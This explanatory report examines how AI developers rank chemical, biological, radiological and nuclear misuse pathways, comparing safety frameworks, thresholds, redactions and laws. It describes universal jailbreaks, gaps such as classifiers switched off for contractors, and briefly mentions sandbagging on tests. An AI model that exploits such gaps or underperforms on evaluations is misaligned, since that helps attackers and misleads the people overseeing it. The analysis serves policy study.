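# How AI developers decide which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse pathways to defend against first

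## What a misuse pathway is and why developers must choose

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people through toxic chemicals, disease-causing organisms and their toxins, radioactive material, or a nuclear explosion. International treaties ban the chemical and biological kinds, and terrorist attacks with them have so far been rare. Large AI models are good at the biology and chemistry that a medical researcher needs, and some of that knowledge would also help an attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) attributes the danger to deliberate misuse, in which a capable model helps someone who already wants to cause mass harm do so more efficiently and effectively.

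AI developers test their models for help of this kind and build safeguards against it. They cannot cover every weapon, type of attacker and way of accessing a model, so they rank them by priority. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its ranking in a standing policy and in risk reports that it plans to publish every three to six months.

### The basic terms

A *weapon pathway* is the route from intent, through obtaining a weapon, to using it. The *threat actor* is the person, group or state that would attempt that route.

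*Uplift* is the help a person gets from an AI model beyond what they could get without it. Researchers can measure it by giving two groups the same planning task and only one of them the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes one such trial. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and people with Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards switched off, scored 63 per cent. Anthropic gives the uplift as the ratio of these scores, 2.53.

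The size of the number depends on what "without it" means, and Anthropic has defined that baseline in different ways. In May 2025, Anthropic aimed its new safeguards at help that adds to what is possible without any large language model. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), uplift means capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else". On a strict reading of that last definition, a model provides no uplift if a rival's model is just as good, even though the same help could count as a great deal under another baseline.

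A *threat model* is an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what pathway, with what help from the model, and how much harm would follow. Anthropic's February report describes two for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. In the first, an individual or small group with modest resources seeks a known weapon, and the model raises novices towards expert skill. In the second, a moderately resourced team, which may include experts, tries to create something new, and the model helps roughly as much as a group of world-class specialists would. Chin points out that the phrase "threat modelling" presupposes a threat actor, and prefers a broader term for AI risks in general. The narrower phrase fits CBRN misuse, which always involves someone who intends harm.

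Every pathway has a *bottleneck*, the stage or resource that most limits an attempt, such as knowledge, practical skill, materials or organisation. Bottlenecks explain why Anthropic narrowed its analysis from CBRN to chemical and biological weapons. The company judges that knowledge can speed up the development of these weapons much more, whereas access to materials holds back radiological and nuclear attempts. Anthropic calls the narrower focus right "for the time being" and still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risk.

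A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic (2026) rewrote it in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. The February wording required that the model could significantly help, for example, an expert-backed team, and that the potential damage was far beyond that of COVID-19. The current wording requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but it demands more ability, because the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

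Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold takes judgment. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. Under the February wording of the threshold, that view would have gone a long way towards showing that the model had crossed it, at least if the potential damage was large enough, but under the May wording it does not settle the matter.

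### Which weapon, and which way in

A developer deciding what to defend against first has to make two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is which weapon pathways matter most, for example whether a small group seeking a known biological weapon is a more pressing worry than a state-backed team designing a new one. The second is which *access routes* to close first. An access route is the way a malicious user gets sustained help from a model that has safeguards. The user might find a published *jailbreak* (a way of defeating the safeguards), abuse an exemption meant for a trusted customer, or steal the model.

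The evidence for one choice is of little help in making the other. For example, the history of terrorism is relevant to who might want a biological weapon, but not to how quickly a company repairs a jailbreak. A developer could rank the weapons perfectly and still leave a way around its safeguards.

Anthropic left one pathway open, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a later risk report from the company. Anthropic relies on *classifiers*, separate models that read requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened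 out even a CB-1 threat actor. Anthropic could not have closed this gap by judging better which weapon is worst.

### Why nobody can guard against everything

Good evidence about uplift is slow to gather. The trial above studied only how people might plan to acquire one class of weapon. Participants had two days to draft their plans, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results against a detailed rubric. A developer that distinguished five weapon types, four kinds of actor and three stages would need sixty trials for every new model to cover each combination. Anthropic reserves these more expensive trials for models below its frontier, where it is unsure whether lighter safeguards would be enough. Its strongest models get the heavier safeguards without a new trial, which is why the February report gives trial results for Opus 4 rather than for the newer Opus 4.6.

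Even after a trial is finished, Anthropic says it is hard to infer from a strong test score how much help a real attacker would get over months. The company does not know how skilled such attackers are. Experts disagree about the importance of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. The tests also use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

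A developer could avoid the choice by blocking the whole subject, and Anthropic has tried something close to that. When it launched Fable 5, a model that it thought could significantly help a malicious actor, it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but argued that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in its own testing. The change restored the stronger model for people with questions about a lab result or a biology course, but mostly not for virologists, toxicologists and drug designers. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

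This problem is hard to solve with more effort alone because beneficial and harmful uses overlap. For example, the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. In February, Anthropic doubted whether any way of making the risk from novel weapons very low would justify the harm to beneficial research.

Developers must also decide which attackers a safeguard should stop. Anthropic assumes a non-expert whose project takes months and who returns to the model dozens of times over several weeks. For this attacker, the main concern is a *universal* jailbreak, which works across most questions in a domain, especially one that leaves the quality of the answers intact. The May 2025 safeguards therefore did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or withhold single facts that anyone can look up. The design does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about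 ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders.

Those exclusions are defensible, since Anthropic says it does not yet have the security needed to stop such attackers from stealing its models. But the exclusions depend on uncertain assumptions about who will attack. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short exchanges turned out to give real help, though it thinks the safeguards would still reduce the risk.

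Developers therefore concentrate on a few risks. Anthropic argues that working closely on a few risks produces stronger safeguards than working thinly on many, and that some of those safeguards carry over to other risks. It focused much of its early testing and protection on biological weapons because of how severe the consequences could be. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes five criteria for narrowing its own list of risks.

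### Likelihood and salience

*Likelihood* is the probability that someone attempts a pathway and succeeds within a stated period. *Salience* is how strongly a pathway stands out to the people assessing risk. A nervous flyer worries about the flight and not the drive to the airport because air crashes are vivid and kill many people at once, even though driving is more dangerous per mile.

An engineered pandemic is among the most vivid risks. Anthropic candidly describes its February report as covering a few "particularly salient catastrophic risks", but this wording leaves it unclear how much likelihood influenced the selection.

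A pathway can be a priority even if it is unlikely to lead to harm. Anthropic considers the full sequence behind a novel weapon (a well-resourced attempt, success in development, then release) highly unlikely, but prioritizes it because the damage could be so great. This reasoning uses *expected damages*, which are the probability of each harm times its size, added up. For example, a hypothetical 1-in-10,000 chance per year of ten million deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, while a 1-in-10 chance per year of a hundred deaths comes to ten.

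It ranks higher, however, because of an assumed probability that nobody has observed. If that probability were 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would fall to one death a year and the ranking would reverse. People tend to judge an event more probable when they can picture it easily, so an assessor who has spent months imagining one pathway in detail may overestimate its probability without noticing, and the resulting calculation will look just as sound. Numerical risk models refine the calculation by trying to count only the harm that AI adds, but they depend on the same kind of guess.

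### Marginal and absolute risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that one developer's systems add to the risk from everyone else's. *Absolute risk*, as Anthropic uses the term, is the risk the whole industry would impose if all developers had similar models and practices. Suppose six companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change little, since a malicious user would go to one of the other five. Each company's marginal risk is therefore small, even though the absolute risk may be very large.

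Marginal risk also differs from uplift. Uplift compares a person who has the model with the same person without it, while marginal risk compares a world that has both this developer's model and its rivals' models with a world that has only the rivals' models. A model can therefore provide high uplift but add almost no marginal risk if rival models offer similar help.

The choice of measure can change which pathway a developer defends against first. A developer that ranks pathways by marginal risk will focus most on those where its model is more capable than competing models. If it ranks them by absolute risk, it will focus on the pathways that would be worst if every developer were equally careless, even where withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk.

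Anthropic's policy used to promise acceptable absolute risk whatever other companies did. The version in force since February 2026 drops that promise. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. But every company in the six-company example could reason the same way. As a check on itself, Anthropic undertakes to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. When marginal reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board must approve it, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a governance research centre, treats the reporting rules as a way for Anthropic to signal that industry-level risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. So far absolute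 and marginal risk have not diverged, and the February report puts both at "very low but not negligible" for known CB weapons.

### What the public versions leave out

Published threat models are incomplete. Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as the main reasons for redacting a risk report. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* cites misuse and commercial sensitivity for its redactions, and Anthropic (2026) adds that it does not want its safety roadmap to reveal too much about its current protections to threat actors. The safety reason is strong for CBRN weapons, because an attacker could use a complete threat model to learn which steps matter most and where the defences are weakest.

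Redactions in the February report make its ranking harder for outsiders to check. The report lists eight access routes but redacts one of them, along with a section on safeguards and an entire appendix. Anthropic ranks publicly known universal jailbreaks first. Outside readers can follow the reasons for this but cannot compare that route with the redacted one.

The contractor episode shows how much readers can miss because of such gaps. In February Anthropic wrote that, apart from two notable cases (a life sciences company and a product for users with US security clearances), exemptions from its classifiers covered a few hundred users. It redacted some of the accompanying detail. At the time, tens of thousands of contractors were working without those classifiers. Outside readers could not tell from the published text whether the company had overlooked the contractors, counted them separately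 or discussed them in a redacted passage.

Outside review could fill part of the gap, but the rule that compels it is narrow. Anthropic must commission a review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The "highly capable" label depends on automating AI research, not on weapons, and GovAI calls it a very high bar. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five redacted passages of the February report, but it was reviewing the part on automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any section, but the commentator thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. At least 200 employees receive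 the unredacted text and can object if the public version hides too much.

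## The selection criteria in developers' published frameworks

Developers redact their risk reports, but they publish the policies that govern those reports. Twelve companies that made commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit have published such a policy, usually called a safety framework. These frameworks are the best public record of how companies say they choose which dangers to work on, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, yet released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

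### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three Tracked Categories, the areas in which the company tests its frontier models before release and prepares safeguards in advance: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability joins the list only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says that Meta's framework influenced these criteria. A capability that does not meet all these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm may go on a separate list of Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting the same kind of thresholds.

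A risk is *plausible* if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm. This criterion excludes vague concerns that nobody can trace from a model's answers to a casualty, but it excludes little else, because every step in a pathway can make sense even when the whole sequence has almost no chance of happening.

A risk is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. Even a very dangerous pathway can be left off the list if it fails this criterion. Nuclear weapons are the most likely example, because much of the knowledge a test would have to cover is secret.

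OpenAI counts harm as *severe* if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A chemical attack that killed two hundred people and gravely injured five hundred more would fall short. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below this level, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

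An outcome is *net new* if nobody could bring it about with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. The assessor considers the scale of the harm, the threat actor and the cost, so the result depends heavily on how specifically the outcome is described. A weapon that a state laboratory could already make in 2021 is not net new for that state, but it would be for one science graduate. Even the state's weapon could qualify if AI made it far cheaper. The criterion mostly removes cases in which the model does not change who could cause the harm, its scale or its cost.

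The last criterion requires harm that people feel immediately (*instantaneous*) or that becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists (*irremediable*). A slow harm that a government could notice and reverse does not qualify. A pandemic unfolds over months, so it would have to qualify mainly as irremediable. Read literally, the criterion might exclude a disease for which a country already had enough vaccine, and better public-health defences could in principle remove a pathway from the list.

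None of the five criteria is about how likely a pathway is. OpenAI's reason is that past deployments teach a developer about existing risks, but a new kind of severe harm may need safeguards before it has ever happened. OpenAI considers likelihood later, after it has decided what to test, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough for a particular release. Among the weapons that meet the criteria, it puts biological ones ahead of chemical ones because of their higher potential severity, without accounting for probability.

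### The High and Critical thresholds

*High* is one of two capability thresholds that OpenAI sets for each tracked category. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches it if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model.

OpenAI classes a model as *Critical* if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top class, where agents combine high mortality with easy transmission. A model is also Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI must protect a Critical model even during development, and it commits to halting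 further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

For the High threshold, OpenAI counts only the help that goes beyond unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This fixed baseline shows a developer the total gain across successive releases. If three models released a year apart each made a novice slightly more capable than the one before, comparing each model only with its predecessor would show three small steps and miss their combined effect.

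A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it counts help that people can now get from another developer's model. OpenAI addresses this in a separate clause on marginal risk. It may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The threshold itself stays the same. Outsiders can follow this more easily than a baseline that shifts with the market, because OpenAI has to announce when competition has changed its behaviour.

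In the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI planned to rate catastrophic risk in several categories before and after mitigation. In the 2025 version, it dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, which had no role in its operations, and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list.

OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework again. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in the document, much of which dates from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) ties the rewrite to a model that had neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the immediate pressure came from hacking rather than biology. OpenAI was still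 using the biological tiers that autumn. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has separate sections on the evaluations for High and for Critical biological capabilities.

### Anthropic's route through threat models

Anthropic started from the threat model rather than from a list of entry criteria. For models that needed comprehensive testing, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (effective May 2025) required a compelling case that the company had mapped "the most likely and consequential threat models", as Stelling and colleagues quote it. The changes Anthropic lists for versions 2.1 and 2.2 do not affect this requirement, which suggests it dates from version 2.0 of October 2024.

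The wording is more demanding than OpenAI's criteria because it covers likelihood as well as consequence. But it does not specify who must find the case compelling, so Anthropic could meet the requirement on its own judgment alone. Stelling and colleagues observe that Anthropic expected independent validation of its threat modelling for model security, but made no such provision for its main risk domains, such as weapons.

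Anthropic has also changed which attackers the upper end of its scale covers. In March 2025 it added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. After it rewrote the policy in February 2026, CB-2 covered teams with expert backing, whether or not they belonged to a state. Version 3.3, in May 2026, introduced the current wording, which refers to a scarce specialist and a lower level of damage.

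Some rewording is reasonable, because a company should be able to correct its first guess at a threshold. But anyone comparing Anthropic's verdicts on a 2025 model and a 2026 model has to check which attacker and what level of damage Anthropic had in mind each time. Anthropic makes this possible by publishing marked-up copies of most of its framework's recent versions.

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold both concern known weapons and people with basic technical training. CB-1 covers use as well as acquisition, while OpenAI's wording covers only creating the threat. Neither company quantifies the help required, which Anthropic describes as "significant" and OpenAI as "meaningful".

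The upper thresholds differ more, so the two companies could agree on every test result for a model and still assign it to different levels. If a model could run a laboratory by itself and produce an agent that governments already regulate, OpenAI would classify it as Critical because no human took part. Anthropic's policy would place it under CB-1 because the agent is a known weapon. CB-2 would apply only if the model could also help with something new.

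Since version 3.0, Anthropic has relied more on its risk reports, which it describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. The February 2026 report states its conclusion on known chemical and biological weapons in words rather than as a figure: "very low but not negligible". This wording shows that Anthropic has considered likelihood, but it gives readers little basis for comparing this pathway with another that is also rated very low.

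### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, the capability levels at which it thinks a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it made their definitions more precise to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and that its assessments now end with an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. On 17 April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. This may partly answer a criticism by Stelling and colleagues that most domains had a single critical level, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have tiers. Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm", so an outsider cannot tell whether the company would rank a likely chemical attack with dozens of deaths above or below an unlikely pandemic.

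In the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Meta starts by naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain. It then uses threat modelling to write scenarios that could produce each outcome, traces the causal pathways, and lists examples of the abilities a model would need. For instance, one of its cyber outcomes is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. The matching scenario describes the attacker's goal and method, and the matching ability is professional-level skill in hacking exercises.

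A developer that starts with a capability it knows how to test will tend to find the harms that capability makes easier. Starting with the harm may reveal a pathway the developer has no test for yet, but it will miss any outcome that nobody thought to list.

Meta applies its strictest response only if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Read literally, this means that if two rival models could each enable the same attack, neither developer would have to stop, because neither model enables it uniquely. OpenAI compares models against a fixed 2021 baseline, so it would count the help from both.

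xAI maps pathways step by step. It says that it identifies critical steps in major risk scenarios, and it publishes five such steps for the use of AI in designing a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry. The natural use for such a list is to find the steps at which refusing help would do most to hold a user back, in other words the bottlenecks. But a map of the steps is only half of a defence. xAI came second of the twelve companies for risk modelling and last for risk treatment, the part of the study that covers safeguards, with 5 per cent. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft framework.

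The table compares the frameworks. Its entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on Stelling and colleagues, and a dash means they report nothing specific on that point.

| Developer | Threat actor | Weapon class | Baseline | Severity | Test of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical | Tools of 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None for joining the list; considered when judging safeguards |
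| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Novel; also regulated biological agents if the model works alone | None in the threshold itself | As for High, with millions of deaths possible | As for High |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known chemical or biological | Has varied: no language model, or the best models of 2023 | Catastrophic damage | Judgment in words, in risk reports |
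| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-funded teams that lack a leading specialist | Novel chemical or biological | Has varied | Comparable to COVID-19 | As for CB-1 |
| Google DeepMind | — | CBRN | — | "Severe harm", undefined | No published probability |
| Meta | — | — | Model must "uniquely enable" the scenario | Named catastrophic outcomes in each domain | No published probability |
| xAI | Malicious users | Weapons of mass destruction | — | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | No published probability |

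Differences in severity thresholds alone could change a developer's priorities. An attack that killed 150 people would meet xAI's threshold but fall far below the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Companies with a high threshold will lean towards defending against pandemics, while a lower threshold covers more chemical attacks, which are smaller but might be more frequent.

### What the law adds

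Until recently, companies could choose these criteria freely, but two laws now limit their choice. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set risk management standards. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework.

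In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. In it, OpenAI commits to developing scenarios and threat models for how a systemic risk could materialise. It also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN risks, which its five criteria do not require. OpenAI (2026) adds that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

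The two OpenAI documents cover different risks. For legal purposes, the company counts any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The hypothetical chemical attack with two hundred deaths exceeds this threshold, although it fell short of "severe" under the Preparedness Framework. Harmful manipulation is a separate category in the legal document, whereas OpenAI had handled it outside the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the criteria. The legal document also treats CBRN as a single category, which includes nuclear and radiological weapons.

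In practice, less changes for nuclear and radiological weapons than the CBRN heading implies. OpenAI divides CBRN risk into three tiers. The lowest describes models that offer little beyond public information, or a minor boost to experts. The upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word and mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it will keep researching threat models for nuclear and radiological weapons, but a model could become much more useful for either without reaching a higher tier as written. OpenAI also estimates likelihood, but the legal framework publishes only these capability descriptions, not the estimates.

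Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. A promise to assess "severe" risks "as appropriate" is very hard to break. A company that published a ranked list of pathways, with a probability for each, would give a regulator much more to enforce. The law therefore pushes developers to describe how they choose pathways, but also gives them a reason to keep the description vague.

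### Does measurability hide some pathways?

Developers have good reason to insist on measurement, because a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Heavy safeguards also block legitimate science, and nobody could hold a developer accountable if it could impose or waive them without a test. However, requiring measurement may exclude some pathways that are hard to measure for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

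OpenAI gives two kinds of reasons for moving nuclear weapons to its research list. The first concerns measurement. The information needed to build a working weapon is classified, and nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as access to the necessary material and equipment, which affect how far a model's help would get anyone. Anthropic narrowed its own focus because of materials alone, so nuclear weapons might well have become a lower priority even if the tests had been easy to write.

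Radiological weapons are a better test of the worry because OpenAI's explanation hardly applies to them. Its passage on secrecy and materials is about nuclear weapons. OpenAI says only that radiological risks are related to nuclear risks but distinct, that its nuclear work informs its radiological work, and that it will research nuclear risks first because they are likely to be much more severe. It does not say which of the five criteria a radiological attack fails. Stelling and colleagues make the same complaint more generally, that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but do not explain why the excluded categories do not meet them.

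Cohere, a smaller developer, is more open about its reasoning. It sets aside nuclear and radiological risks because, it says, studies of their likelihood are immature and often lack a clear threat model. This treats a shortage of research as evidence of safety. The exclusion could also perpetuate itself, because a company that has excluded a risk has little reason to pay for studies that might change its decision.

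OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear and radiological weapons, even though these are not on its tracked list, and tests how well the models do so. A jump in a model's biological capabilities can oblige OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before release. If nuclear or radiological capabilities jump, it plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it has published no capability level at which it must do so. OpenAI presented its research list as a place to develop threat models and better tests, so a category could move to the tracked list once the tests exist.

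Uncertainty also has different effects on the two lists. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A weak measurement therefore leads to more protection within a tracked category, but it is a reason not to move a new risk onto the tracked list. A developer worried about this could also apply the cautious rule when deciding which risks to track. OpenAI already does something similar for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on a test. If OpenAI cannot overcome the problem, it may assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability.

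OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it prioritises biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole chemical and biological category. These tests could miss a model that was unusually strong in chemistry but ordinary in biology. Automated tests also work best for questions with a gradable answer, such as whether a model can help to solve a laboratory problem. It is much harder to score whether a group could stay organised and motivated for a year. OpenAI partly compensates with "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and expert testing, but these are optional and expensive.

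Some pathways get less attention because their risks are harder to measure, and radiological weapons are the clearest case. OpenAI may be right to rank a radiological attack low, and the documents do not show otherwise, but it has not published an argument for doing so.

### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, working at the organisation SaferAI, first published their grading of all twelve frameworks in December 2025 and have since revised it. They took 65 criteria from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every company on each from 0 to 100 per cent. A company scores 0 on a criterion it does not mention, 25 for partial treatment, and 50 for moderate treatment with important gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another first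 scored those about governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Meta scored 21 per cent, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median was 18. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54 per cent.

The order changes for risk modelling, the part most relevant to the choice of pathways. Meta scores highest at 41 per cent, followed by xAI at 31 per cent, because they publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways. The other ten companies score between 4 and 29 per cent. No company publishes a severity or probability score for any of its risk models, and none states the risk it is willing to accept as a combination of probability and severity.

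On a narrower criterion, whether a company gives priority to the most severe and probable risks, scores range from 0 to 75 per cent. Cohere scores highest, although it ranks last overall with 8 per cent. It says it first identifies risks from its models' capabilities, then assesses the likelihood and severity of each harm, and it publishes ratings from low to very high. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but does not seem to connect it to any scenario. Both companies have a way to rank risks but lack detailed pathways to apply it to. Meta and xAI have described pathways but do not assign probabilities to them.

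Stelling and colleagues graded only the published frameworks, so a company with good private threat models and a thin public document scores badly. They credit a company for describing a process, even if the process is poor. Their benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos also co-authored the grading. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company that came third, write its framework. AI Lab Watch, which drew on wider evidence, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

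This does little to weaken the finding on likelihood, because the finding concerns something missing from every published framework, not a fine judgment about quality. Companies may make private estimates, and OpenAI says it does. But the likelihood of an attack depends on who wants to carry one out and what they can already do, and a company cannot learn either from testing its own model. Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10 per cent or less on watching for changes in risk outside their own models, such as attackers becoming more capable. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50 per cent, for taking account of information from sources other than model testing. Meta scored 25 per cent for recognising that lack of money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

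## Expert arguments about which weapons to put first

A company cannot learn from its own model who wants to carry out an attack, so it has to rely on argument and outside experts. Anthropic and OpenAI both put biological weapons first. In its February report, Anthropic explains why it ranks chemical and biological weapons above radiological and nuclear ones, and biological weapons above chemical ones.

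### The case for biology first

Anthropic's argument runs as follows:

1. Radiological and nuclear attempts depend more on access to materials, while chemical and biological attempts depend more on knowledge.
2. AI models supply knowledge.
3. AI therefore adds more to the risk from chemical and biological weapons.
4. A single attack with a disease that spreads could cause a catastrophe. Chemical attackers would probably have to repeat many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect them.
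5. Developers should therefore defend first against biological weapons with pandemic potential.

The claim about materials is relative, because biological weapons require materials too. If those were very hard to get, a novice could learn everything from a model and still be unable to make a weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that progress in biotechnology has lowered some of the material barriers that once protected the public by accident. The case for putting biological weapons first therefore depends both on knowledge being scarce and on materials becoming easier to get.

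Experts also disagree about how much of the missing knowledge a model can supply, because some of it is tacit. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive. His case suggests that a determined person can pick up practical skills, but because those skills were chemical, it is at least as good a reason to worry about chemical weapons as about biological ones.

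The second premise is weaker than it looks, because knowing how to obtain materials is also knowledge. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, warn that advanced AI can help people bypass export controls and hide their tracks. If they are right, a model could ease a shortage of materials as well as expertise, which would remove part of the reason for ranking radiological and nuclear weapons low.

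The argument for putting biological weapons ahead of chemical ones rests mostly on scale. Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, and an International Monetary Fund projection of $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. If a chemical attack killed 200 people and a pandemic killed ten million, the chemical attack would have to be 50,000 times as likely to have the same expected death toll, so an assessor could be badly wrong about both probabilities and still rank the two correctly.

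But that calculation compares a chemical attack with a pandemic, and most ways of using biology as a weapon would not start one. Some biological agents do not pass from person to person, and an attack with one of them would be closer in scale to a chemical attack. Anthropic's top priority "for the time being" is diseases with pandemic potential, not all biological weapons, and it says it will keep examining chemical threats.

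The point about detection assumes that police could catch the attacker between attacks. This fits an individual or a small group reasonably well, but not a state with a stockpile. Detection would also come too late for the first victims, so the argument explains why chemical attacks are less likely to become catastrophic in Anthropic's sense, but not how much protection people need from smaller attacks.

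Anthropic gives two further reasons for starting with prevention. It thinks robust defences against biological and chemical weapons are hard to build, unlike defences against hacking, and it expects few early warning signs of an attack. It concludes that even a relatively modest increase in the risk should be a high priority.

This ranking rests mainly on a forecast about what AI will change, because past attacks give it little direct support. As one of its criteria, Anthropic checks threats against past events and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties, so they qualify for high priority only under that exception. Anthropic says preliminary analysis suggests that AI could materially increase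 the likelihood of such attacks, but that the methods are still very uncertain.

### What became of nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI's 2023 framework treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a single category. The 2025 version split it, keeping biological and chemical threats on the tracked list and moving radiological and nuclear threats to the research list.

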